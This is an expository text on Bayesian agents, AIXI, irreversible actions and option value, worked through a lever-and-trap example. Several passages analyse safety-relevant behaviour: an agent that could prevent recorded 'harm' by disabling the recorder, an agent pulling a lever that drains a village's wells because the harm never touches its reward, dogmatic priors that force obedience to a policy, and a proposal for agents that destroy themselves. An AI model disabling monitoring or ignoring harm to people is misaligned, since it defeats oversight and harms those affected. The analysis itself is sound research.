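A quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value is a supermartingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if such a quantity is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. Applied to the inverse weight, this gives

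$$P^\pi_\mu\!\left[\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t}) \le \frac{w(\mu)}{c} \ \text{ for some } t \,\right] \le \frac{1}{c}$$

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01, and let $c = 100$. Then the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.0001 is at most 1%, however long the agent runs. Cohen and Hutter note that this bound holds under any policy.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the inequality with a share price that is never expected to rise. In the example, the inverse weight starts at 100, so an investor buys a share for 100 and plans to hold it until the price reaches 10,000. If the chance of that were more than 1%, the investor would make money on average, which is impossible with such a share. The inequality is the main step both in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem for an agent that plans for the worst case and in Bengio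 and colleagues' bound on the probability that an action does harm.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the inequality can't be made much stronger. Suppose there are only two candidate environments, and the true one has a prior weight of 0.01. At the first step, a signal appears with probability 0.01 in the true environment and probability 1 in the other. From the second step on, the two are identical. If the signal appears, the true environment's weight falls to 0.000101 and stays there forever, because later observations are equally likely in both environments. The agent's predictions are still perfect from the second step on.

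### Actions the agent never takes

In the last example, it doesn't matter that the agent believes in the wrong environment. Hutter writes that the aim in prediction is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment. This is reasonable for weather forecasters, because their forecasts don't change the weather and they find out when they are wrong. But an agent that decides against pulling a lever doesn't find out what pulling it would have done.

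On-policy learning means learning the value of the policy the agent follows, and off-policy learning means learning the value of a different policy. The convergence results above are on-policy. The probabilities $P^\pi_\xi$ and $P^\pi_\mu$ both refer to histories in which the agent follows its own policy $\pi$, and they merge only for these histories. The agent can also use $\xi$ to calculate the value of a policy it doesn't follow, but this estimate can stay wrong forever.

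Bayes' rule shows why. The ratio between the weights of two candidates is

$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}{w(\nu' \mid h_{<t})} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\nu')} \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \frac{\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)}{\nu'(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)}$$

If the two candidates differ only after an action the agent has never taken, every factor in the product is 1 and the ratio stays at its prior value. This is why the agent learned nothing about the lever by playing safe before there was a warning light.

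The warning light helps distinguish the good environment from the ordinary trap, but not from an environment where the light blinks just as rarely. Suppose the class also contains such an environment, called "faulty light", where the lever yields 0 forever. The prior weights are 0.7 for the good environment, 0.2 for the trap and 0.1 for the faulty light.

| What the agent has seen | Good | Trap | Faulty light | Probability that pulling is a disaster |
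|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| One blink | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
| Five quiet steps | 0.817 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.183 |
| 100 steps, 10 of them with a blink | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The good environment remains seven times as probable as the one with the faulty light in every row. If the agent is in the good environment, the probability of disaster settles at one in eight. Watching the light for longer won't lower it, because only pulling the lever would show which of the two environments the agent is in.

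Cohen and Hutter use a general result of this kind, called "merge or leave". With probability 1, each candidate either loses all its weight in the limit (it leaves) or its predictions about everything that will happen under the agent's own policy converge to those of the true environment (it merges). In the lever example, the trap candidate leaves and the faulty-light candidate merges. The candidates that keep their weight all end up making the same predictions about the agent's own policy, but their predictions about what would happen if it did something else can differ completely.

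Leike points out that an agent that underestimates the value of another policy may never follow it, and so never discover the mistake. The agent is more likely to correct an overestimate, because it has a reason to try the policy. But if the policy involves pulling a lever that turns out to be a trap, the agent will discover its mistake too late.

An agent can sometimes learn about an action without taking it, if the candidates in its class connect that action to something it can observe. The warning light is one such connection. Bengio and colleagues use another in an experiment where an agent chooses among ten options. Each option's average reward depends on its known features and on one hidden list of numbers that all the options share, so trying any option gives evidence about the others. The maze model with independent tiles has no such connections.

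The agent can also learn what would happen under another policy by sometimes acting as that policy would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's predictions for the other policy over any fixed number of steps become accurate if the agent always gives each action at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other policy gives it. To meet this condition for a policy that pulls the lever, the agent has to risk pulling it.

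Look-alikes can also arise from the way people collect data. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories about an agent's data on harm. Under one, the data show whether harm has occurred, and under the other, whether harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories give the same probabilities to all the data, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the recording fails, the data follow the second theory, so the first loses weight on average. That is unfortunate, because an agent that believed the second theory could prevent all "harm" by disabling the recorder.

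### Independent data and one continuing history

These results may seem to conflict with the familiar statistical fact that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the truth given enough data. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this for independent observations from the same distribution. If the class of theories is countable, the true theory has positive prior weight, and no two theories are the same distribution, then the posterior weight of the true theory converges to 1 with probability 1.

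This is because each independent observation adds, on average, a fixed positive amount to the log odds in favour of the truth over any given rival. The warning light provides such observations while the agent plays safe. If the lever is a trap, each step adds about 0.15 to the log odds against the good environment, so 100 steps typically multiply the odds by more than four million.

In a single continuing history, the total evidence between two candidates can be finite even if the history is infinite. This happens, for example, when they differ only at the first step, or only after an event that never happens. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, every candidate's weight still converges to a limit and the limits add up to 1, so even in an infinite class no weight is lost to ever more obscure candidates. The true environment's limit is always above zero, but it can be very small.

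Bengio and colleagues suggest that an agent could obtain independent data by running a fixed policy many times and sampling at random from the recorded steps. This would restore the guarantee, but only for theories that are different distributions over the data. If the fixed policy never pulls the lever, the good environment and the faulty light produce the same data and count as one theory. Even a million independent records of people not pulling the lever would leave the probability of a faulty light at one in eight. Bengio and colleagues add in a footnote that one can derive the effects of an action in some state from a theory only if the theory gives that state and action a positive probability of appearing in the data.

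## Choosing the action with the highest expected value

The posterior weights describe what the agent believes, but it still needs a rule for acting on them. The standard rule is to follow the policy with the highest expected value, averaging over the noise within each environment and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. An agent that does this is Bayes-optimal.

Leike derives a simple formula for the quantity the agent maximises. The value of a policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidate environments:

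$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The same policy $\pi$ appears in every term because the agent doesn't know whether it is in the good environment or the trap environment, so it can't choose a separate policy for each. But a policy can react to observations. For example, "inspect, then pull if the result is good and play safe if it is bad" is a single policy that leads to different actions in the two environments.

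An agent that knew its environment would get $V^*_\nu$ in each case, which is at least as good on average:

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The difference between the two sides is what the agent would gain, on average, if someone told it the true environment before it acted. For the lever, the right-hand side is $(1-p) \times 1 + p \times 0.5 = 1 - p/2$.

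### Planning over future beliefs

To find the best policy, the agent works through its possible futures one step at a time. The Bellman equation for the mixture is

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \xi(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \big[(1-\gamma)\, r_t + \gamma\, V^*_\xi(h_{<t+1})\big]$$

The value on the right is for a history one step longer, so it depends on the weights the agent would have after seeing $o_t$ and $r_t$. The agent therefore accounts for how its beliefs would change, as well as for future events, when it plans.

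Suppose the probability of the trap is 0.3. If the agent inspects, then with probability 0.7 it finds that the environment is good, pulls the lever and gets a value of 1 from then on. With probability 0.3 it finds the trap, plays safe and gets 0.5. Inspecting gives no reward this step, so its value is $0.9 \times (0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.765$. Pulling the lever immediately has a value of 0.7.

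Now take an agent that plans with its present weights and ignores that they will change. It expects to learn nothing from the inspection and to pull the lever anyway, one step later. It therefore values inspecting at $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and pulls the lever instead. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) points out that a planning program has to update the history inside its search because the agent will have extra information at a hypothetical later time.

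A Bayes-optimal agent thus needs no separate instruction to explore. It gathers information whenever it expects doing so to increase its total reward. Leike points out that this agent does explore, although it is commonly described as only exploiting what it already knows. In general classes of environments, however, it doesn't explore everything.

Information is useless to the agent if no result would change what it does. Suppose the agent cannot inspect and has only the warning light, which blinks three times as often in the trap environment. At $p = 0.2$, pulling would beat playing safe even after a blink. Watching for a step before deciding has value 0.77, while pulling at once has value 0.8. At $p = 0.45$, a blink would raise the probability of the trap environment to 0.71, and the agent would play safe. Watching for a step then has value 0.58, while pulling at once has value 0.55.

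### AIXI

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all semicomputable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Veness and colleagues write its choice of action in one line, for an agent that adds up undiscounted rewards from now until $m$ steps ahead:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

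The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1 \dots a_{t+m}$, prints exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \dots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}$. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$. The sum excludes programs that fail to reproduce the agent's past, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. The agent picks the best action at each of its turns and averages over what the environment may do in between.

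No program can compute the last sum exactly, and even if one could, planning over long horizons would take too much computation. With 3 actions and 4 possible combinations of observation and reward at each step, there are $12^{10}$ possible futures over ten steps, about 62 billion.

Researchers disagree about how good AIXI is in principle. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, call it the gold standard for decisions in unknown environments. It achieves the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all environments according to their weights. But this average is $V^\pi_\xi$, the quantity AIXI maximises by definition. Leike objects that the score depends entirely on the choice of prior, and he constructs priors he calls dogmatic, which make AIXI behave very badly. Catt and colleagues acknowledge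 problems with Bayesian optimality but consider it the best criterion available.

### Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes

For an unknown MDP with finitely many states, the same idea takes a more manageable form, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Suppose the agent keeps Dirichlet counts, where $n(s, a, s')$ is the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ has led to state $s'$, plus a starting count. Each state of the new process is a pair $(s, n)$ of a physical state and a complete set of counts. The probability of moving to $s'$ is the agent's current estimate:

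$$P\big((s', n') \mid (s, n), a\big) = \frac{n(s, a, s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s, a, s'')}$$

Here $n'$ is $n$ with $n(s, a, s')$ increased by 1. Each move changes both the physical situation and the agent's beliefs.

The agent knows all the probabilities in this new process because they describe its own beliefs and how those beliefs change, so the learning problem becomes a planning problem. An optimal policy for the Bayes-adaptive MDP is Bayes-optimal for the unknown MDP, but finding one is difficult because the counts can grow without limit, which makes the number of states infinite.

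The simplest case is a choice between slot machines. Suppose one machine always pays 0.55. Another pays either 1 or 0, with a fixed but unknown chance of paying 1, and the agent's counts for the two outcomes both start at 1. The agent's estimate for the unknown machine is 0.5, so an agent that cared only about the next reward would choose the known one. But if it tries the unknown machine once and wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and it can stay there. If it loses, it can go back. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying once and then settling on the better machine has value

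$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.55\right) \approx 0.60$$

This is more than 0.55. John Gittins showed in 1979 how to solve such problems exactly by computing one number for each machine, independently of the others. For this unknown machine the number is about 0.70, so the agent should try it even if the alternative is a guaranteed payment of up to about 0.70 per step.

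Here uncertainty makes the agent bolder. If it knew that the second machine paid exactly half the time, it would never touch it.

### The lever solved

The agent with the lever has three plans worth considering. It can pull immediately, inspect and then do what is best, or play safe forever. (Playing safe for a while before inspecting or pulling is never better than doing the same thing at once, since playing safe teaches the agent nothing.) Their values are

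$$V_{\text{pull}} = 1 - p, \qquad V_{\text{inspect}} = 0.9\left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right), \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$$

| Probability of the trap | Pull | Inspect | Play safe | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.500 | Pull |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.500 | Pull |
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.765 | 0.500 | Inspect |
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.630 | 0.500 | Inspect |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.473 | 0.500 | Play safe |

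The agent pulls without looking when $p$ is below 0.18, inspects when $p$ is between 0.18 and 0.89, and plays safe above that. For other discount factors, it pulls without looking if

$$p < \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2}$$

provided $\gamma$ is above 2/3. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit falls to about 0.02. The more patient agent loses only a hundredth of its value by spending a step on inspection, so it inspects even when a trap is quite unlikely.

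Now change the trap so that it lasts only one step. The agent gets 0 for that step, and afterwards it can play safe for 0.5 as before. If the environment is the trap, pulling has value $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ instead of 0, so overall

$$V_{\text{pull}} = (1-p) + 0.45p = 1 - 0.55p$$

This is higher than the value of inspecting for every $p$ below 1, so the agent never inspects. It pulls unless the probability of the trap is above 0.91. Pulling now serves as a kind of inspection. If the lever is bad, the agent loses no more than it would by inspecting, and if the lever is good, it gets its reward one step sooner.

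The agent is equally uncertain in both versions of the trap. An agent in the permanent trap learns which environment it is in as surely as if it had inspected, but it can no longer use that knowledge. The agent's caution comes from the value of information it can still use.

Leike describes information-seeking agents, which ignore reward and maximise how much they expect to learn about their environment. Pulling and inspecting both settle the question completely, so such an agent is indifferent between them at every value of $p$, and seeking information doesn't protect it from the trap.

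### The economics of irreversibility

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and the future benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average values will make irreversible decisions too often.

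Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a version with two periods. Let $d = 1$ mean that the land is developed and $d = 0$ that it is still wild. The benefit is $B_1(d)$ in the first period and $B_2(d, \nu)$ in the second, where $\nu$ is unknown at first but becomes known before the second decision. If the planner preserves the land now, the expected total benefit is

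$$B_1(0) + \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\max\{B_2(0, \nu),\, B_2(1, \nu)\}\big]$$

The planner will choose after learning $\nu$, so the maximum is inside the average. A planner who forgets about learning puts it outside and gets a lower figure for preservation. The difference is the option value:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\max_d B_2(d, \nu)\big] - \max_d \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[B_2(d, \nu)\big] \ge 0$$

It can't be negative, because a planner who knows $\nu$ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. Developing now has the same value for both planners, since it leaves nothing to decide later.

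For the lever, the option value is the difference between inspecting and spending a step on an inspection without seeing the result:

$$0.9\left[\left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right) - \max(1-p,\; 0.5)\right] = 0.45 \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

It is zero when the agent is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.225 at $p = 0.5$.

Fisher emphasises that none of this requires risk aversion. The planner adds up expected benefits, as the agent adds up expected rewards. He shows that the same formula describes a firm deciding when to build a factory. The option to postpone is valuable only if the firm will learn something by waiting, and what it learns is valuable only if it can still change its plans. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

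A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. At $p = 0.1$, the lever's option value is 0.045, but the agent would lose $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ by pulling one step later, so it is better off pulling now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the same rule for firms, which should invest only when the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. At $p = 0.3$, the agent would lose 0.07 by delaying but gain information worth 0.135, so it inspects, even though pulling has a higher expected value than never pulling.

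### When better information makes people less careful

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) studied how the prospect of better information affects the first decision. He found that for an all-or-nothing choice like the lever, this prospect can only discourage the irreversible option. Future information can make waiting more valuable, but not the irreversible choice, which leaves nothing to decide. An agent that can't inspect pulls the lever whenever $p$ is below 0.5, and being able to inspect lowers this limit to 0.18.

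The result applies only to the first decision. At $p = 0.6$, an agent that can't inspect never pulls, while an agent that can inspect ends up pulling 40% of the time, after learning that pulling is safe.

The effect also holds for some choices about how much of something to do. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, and will pave less now if better information is coming. But the effect can reverse. In another example, a consumer spreads a fixed amount of wealth over three periods, and savings carried into the last period earn an uncertain return. If the consumer will soon learn the return, they may save less in the first period, even though spending is irreversible.

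The effect of better information on saving depends on how quickly the benefit of spending diminishes. Epstein uses a utility function with a parameter $\alpha$, where a higher $\alpha$ means that the benefit of additional spending in a period diminishes faster. Better information increases saving if $\alpha$ is below 1, makes no difference if $\alpha = 1$, and reduces saving if $\alpha$ is above 1.

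For example, let $\alpha = 2$, so that the utility of spending $c$ is $-1/c$. Suppose all three periods have equal weight, and savings keep their value from the first period to the second, then are equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter by the third. A consumer spends 28.9% of their wealth in the first period if they won't learn the return in advance, and 29.7% if they will learn it before the second decision. The information improves the consumer's prospects, which reduces the need to save for a bad outcome. With this utility function, that effect outweighs the benefit of keeping wealth available to use the information.

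*The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, argues that the cautious response is more common than economists had thought. Another version of the paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, says this response is guaranteed if information is more valuable the more flexibility the decision maker has kept. The lever meets this condition because information is worth nothing once the agent has pulled it. The condition might not hold for an agent deciding how much of an irreplaceable fuel supply to burn. Such an agent could burn more now because it expects to learn more later.

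### The argument for caution and its premises

The lever example supports a general argument that uncertainty makes a rational agent careful about irreversible actions. If an action might do permanent harm and the agent could find out first, acting now means deciding without information it could have used. Waiting is better when the chance of avoiding the harm is high enough to justify the delay.

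This argument has four premises: the harm lowers the agent's reward, some candidate environment predicts the harm, the agent can get information before it has to act, and it is patient enough to wait for that information. The agent with the lever inspects at $p = 0.3$ because all four are true, and it would pull the lever if any were false.

| What is different | Pull | Inspect | Play safe | Best action |
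|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.765 | 0.50 | Inspect |
| The trap harms others but still pays 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Pull |
| No candidate contains the trap | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Pull |
| The agent cannot inspect | 0.70 | – | 0.50 | Pull |
| The discount factor is 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Pull |

The first case is a harm that doesn't affect reward. Suppose the lever in the trap environment gives a reward of 1 at every step but also drains the wells of a nearby village. The agent will pull the lever even if it is certain that the wells will drain. Its uncertainty is irrelevant, because nothing it could learn about the wells would change its expected reward. If the agent thought a supervisor might notice and cut its rewards, it would have a reason to check whether the lever drains the wells, but then the harm would affect reward.

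The row without a trap candidate shows what the agent expects, which may be very different from what happens. If the lever is a trap, the agent will still pull it, like the agent in the maze whose map left out a trap. It has no reason to inspect first, because it is already sure of the result.

Even when the agent knows about a danger, it may have no way to investigate it in time. An agent that can't inspect the lever will pull it whenever the probability of a trap is below one half. An agent that can inspect will do the same if the lever works only at the first step, because the lever will have stopped working by the time the agent knows the result.

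An unreliable inspection may not be worth making. Suppose the inspection is wrong one time in five, whichever environment the agent is in, and repeating it always gives the same result. At $p = 0.3$, an agent that inspects would pull after a good result and play safe after a bad one. This plan has an expected value of 0.675, which is lower than the 0.7 from pulling without inspecting.

An agent with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 2/3 or less is too impatient to use a step on inspection, whatever the probability of the trap. An impatient agent also cares little about harm that comes late. Suppose the trap pays 1 for the first $k$ steps and 0 forever after. Even when the agent is certain that it is facing this trap, pulling has value $1 - \gamma^k$, and playing safe has value 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent pulls if there are at least seven good steps, even though it knows it will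 get no reward after them, and with 0.99 it pulls if there are at least 69.

### Accepting a small chance of ruin

Even when all four premises hold, the agent may risk the trap. At $p = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, it pulls the lever without inspecting it first, although an inspection would take one step and protect it completely. This choice is correct by the agent's own standard, because pulling has an expected value of 0.9 and inspecting has 0.855. If a thousand such agents each faced their own lever, and the probability of 0.1 was accurate, about a hundred would be trapped forever, while the others would each gain one step of reward by not inspecting.

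More patience reduces the risk the agent accepts but doesn't eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent inspects at $p = 0.1$ but still pulls without looking at $p = 0.01$. The value of $p$ above which it inspects shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1, but is positive for every discount factor below 1.

The agent also takes larger risks when it has less to lose. If playing safe gave a reward of 0.1 per step instead of 0.5, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would pull without inspecting first whenever the probability of the trap was at most 0.53. It would skip the available inspection because the information would mostly protect a reward of only 0.1.

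An agent that maximizes expected value treats ruin as one more outcome with a low value and a probability, so a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh it if ruin is unlikely enough. An agent that planned for the worst environment it considered credible would refuse to pull as long as the trap was one of those environments, no matter how good the odds were.

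## How the prior and the reward scale decide whether the agent is cautious

In the lever example, the probability $p$ of the trap determines whether the agent pulls, inspects or plays safe. The theory does not specify the starting value of $p$, so the designer has to choose it. This choice matters because experience does not always correct a bad starting value, since the agent gets no direct evidence about actions it never takes.

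### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$, provided the policy keeps earning some reward. They constructed such a prior and called it the dogmatic prior.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture $\xi$ over all semicomputable environments. Let $E$ be the event that the agent takes an action $\pi$ would not take. The look-alike environment $\xi_E$ behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs. This look-alike is semicomputable too, so the class already contains it. The new prior moves most of the weight onto it:

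$$\xi' = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\, \xi_E + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\, \xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the look-alike gets about 99% of the weight. Every other candidate keeps some, so realizability still holds.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their weights unchanged, and after a million steps the look-alike still has 99% of the weight. If the agent continues with $\pi$, it expects $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, because the two parts agree about $\pi$. If it departs from $\pi$, it expects 0 from the look-alike and at most 1 from the rest, so its overall expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

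The theorem follows directly. For every computable policy $\pi$, every such mixture $\xi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a mixture $\xi'$ over the same class such that, after any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(h) \text{ is the only optimal action under } \xi'$$

Leike later extended the proof to classes that don't contain their own mixture, by pairing each candidate with its own look-alike.

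### Caution and obedience

Suppose the policy is "always play safe" and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Even if the ordinary part of the mixture gives the trap a probability of only 0.05, the agent expects 0.5 from playing safe and less than 0.01 from anything else, so it will never pull the lever. It seems we could therefore build a careful agent by choosing a policy that people trust and giving the agent a strong belief that departing from it is ruinous.

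The agent also won't inspect the lever, even though inspecting is harmless and would let it earn nearly twice as much if the lever is good.

The same construction works for the policy "pull the lever at once". If the ordinary part of the mixture gives the trap a probability of 0.95, pulling has a value of 0.05, which is above $\varepsilon$. Playing safe has a value of about 0.005, since the agent is almost certain that it will get nothing if it does anything except pull. So it pulls a lever that it believes is almost certainly a trap. The prior makes the agent afraid of deviating from the policy, and whether this is useful depends entirely on the policy.

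The agent may also stop obeying the policy if the policy's expected reward drops below $\varepsilon$, because it then has little to lose by trying something else. An online discussion of the result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, considers an agent whose prior makes it print "I am stupid" over and over. One commenter points out that people could get it to stop by withholding reward, but if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a rare accidental reward might keep it printing. A long run of bad luck could therefore end the agent's caution even when its designer wants it to keep obeying.

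A dogmatic prior can look ordinary by the usual measure, the number of extra bits needed to translate descriptions from one programming language into another. Leike and Hutter calculate that ordinary programs need only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, in a language that produces the dogmatic prior, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Those 7 bits raise the limit on total mistakes by 7 for an agent that only predicts a deterministic sequence, but they can determine everything an acting agent ever does.

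Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that care only about the first $m$ steps. They define it using a programming language in which every program begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions. The agent doesn't know these bits, so all its actions look equally good and it has no reason to be careful or bold.

### What remains of optimality

These priors undermine the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI is guaranteed the top score on the Legg–Hutter measure only if it plans with the same mixture $\xi$ that the measure uses. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest score any policy can get under $\xi$. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, also scores close to the top if the measure uses a suitable mixture.

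Another standard for judging policies is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. In the original lever example, inspecting and then playing safe whatever the result is not Pareto optimal, because it has value 0.45 in both environments, while playing safe without inspecting has value 0.5 in both.

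In the class of all computable environments, every policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal. To dominate $\pi$, another policy $\tilde\pi$ would have to do better in some environment and worse in none, so the two must act differently after some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and 0 forever if it doesn't. In that environment $\pi$ does better, so $\tilde\pi$ doesn't dominate it. Even inspecting the lever and ignoring the result is Pareto optimal once the class includes an environment that rewards exactly this behaviour.

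Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of programming language. They mention some exceptions, such as ergodic MDPs, where no departure can have permanent consequences. There the Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally if its horizon grows without limit, a condition that the fixed discount factor in the lever example doesn't meet. An agent that looks only one step ahead also succeeds at predicting sequences. A dogmatic prior can hold an agent with a longer horizon to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The one-step agent departs from such a policy whenever it expects the next guess to be wrong, because it then has nothing to lose.

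### Candidates that stop making predictions

A dogmatic prior takes deliberate construction. AIXI has another source of caution that comes from a technical detail of its model class.

Some programs print a few observations and rewards and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the class of semicomputable environments has to include them. Their probabilities for the next observation and reward can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is

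$$L_\nu(h_{<t} a_t) = 1 - \sum_{o_t r_t} \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities of the next observation sum to less than one, as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no further observations takes no further actions, because its policy needs a complete history to choose an action.

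They then prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The value formula multiplies each future reward by the probability of receiving it. The missing probability multiplies no reward, so it contributes 0. The formula therefore sets the value of death to 0 without anyone having to specify it.

### Moving the zero of the reward scale

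If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death, which is worth 0, is the worst outcome, and the agent avoids it. Martin and colleagues consider subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between $-1$ and 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning this would not change which policy is best, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. But here death is still worth 0, which is now the highest possible value. They prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take an action that causes certain death whenever one is available.

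For example, suppose the trap in the lever example ends the interaction instead of giving reward 0 forever, and let $p = 0.95$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values are the same as before and the agent plays safe. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, playing safe has value $-0.5$. Pulling has value 0, because a good lever now gives reward 0 at every step and a fatal one ends the interaction. The agent therefore pulls the lever, and would do so even if it were certain the lever was fatal.

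A smaller shift is enough to make the agent reckless. If the designer subtracts only 0.5, playing safe has value 0 and pulling has value $0.5(1-p)$. The agent then pulls at every $p$ below 1, because dying is worth 0, the same as playing safe.

Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer could exploit this effect. An agent that assigns death a higher value than survival would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, and the designer would not have to specify a forbidden action and guard it. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, because it might do a lot of damage while destroying itself.

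### What an agent learns from surviving

Missing probability also has an odd effect on learning. The longer an agent survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe. Suppose a machine gives the agent a reward of 1 each time the agent uses it. In a risky environment, each use kills the agent with probability 0.1, and in a safe one it never does. The agent starts out thinking the two environments are equally likely. Each time it survives a use, the odds of the risky environment are multiplied by 0.9. If it survives 20 uses, it gives the risky environment a probability of only 0.11.

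If the environment really is risky, about 122 out of 1,000 such agents survive 20 uses, and all the survivors have become more confident that the machine is safe. The agent's observations can never make it less confident, because the only evidence for the risky environment would be its own death, after which it can't update.

Martin and colleagues prove more generally that in any computable environment, however dangerous, the probability AIXI assigns to its next action killing it tends to zero for the actions it takes. The agent becomes less careful about a kind of fatal risk as it survives more of it.

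Their other example has the opposite result. An agent that thinks jumping off a cliff is fatal never jumps, so it can keep believing this whether or not it is true. Its belief persists for the same reason a dogmatic one does, but here the caution is probably justified.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stops making predictions might just be a bad model, rather than a description of an environment where the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They came to the question by letting AIXI pursue goals other than total reward. If a goal assigns a number to each complete history, the designer must decide how to treat histories that break off.

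Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A candidate with missing probability then stands for a set of ordinary distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that here equals the lowest expected value over this set.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so reading missing probability as ignorance gives the usual value, just as reading it as death does. On other reward scales, the two readings can give different values. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but choosing 2 ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The discount factor is 0.5. Always choosing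 1 has value 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing 2 has value 2/3, so the agent prefers the smaller reward. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because no lower reward exists. Always choosing 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

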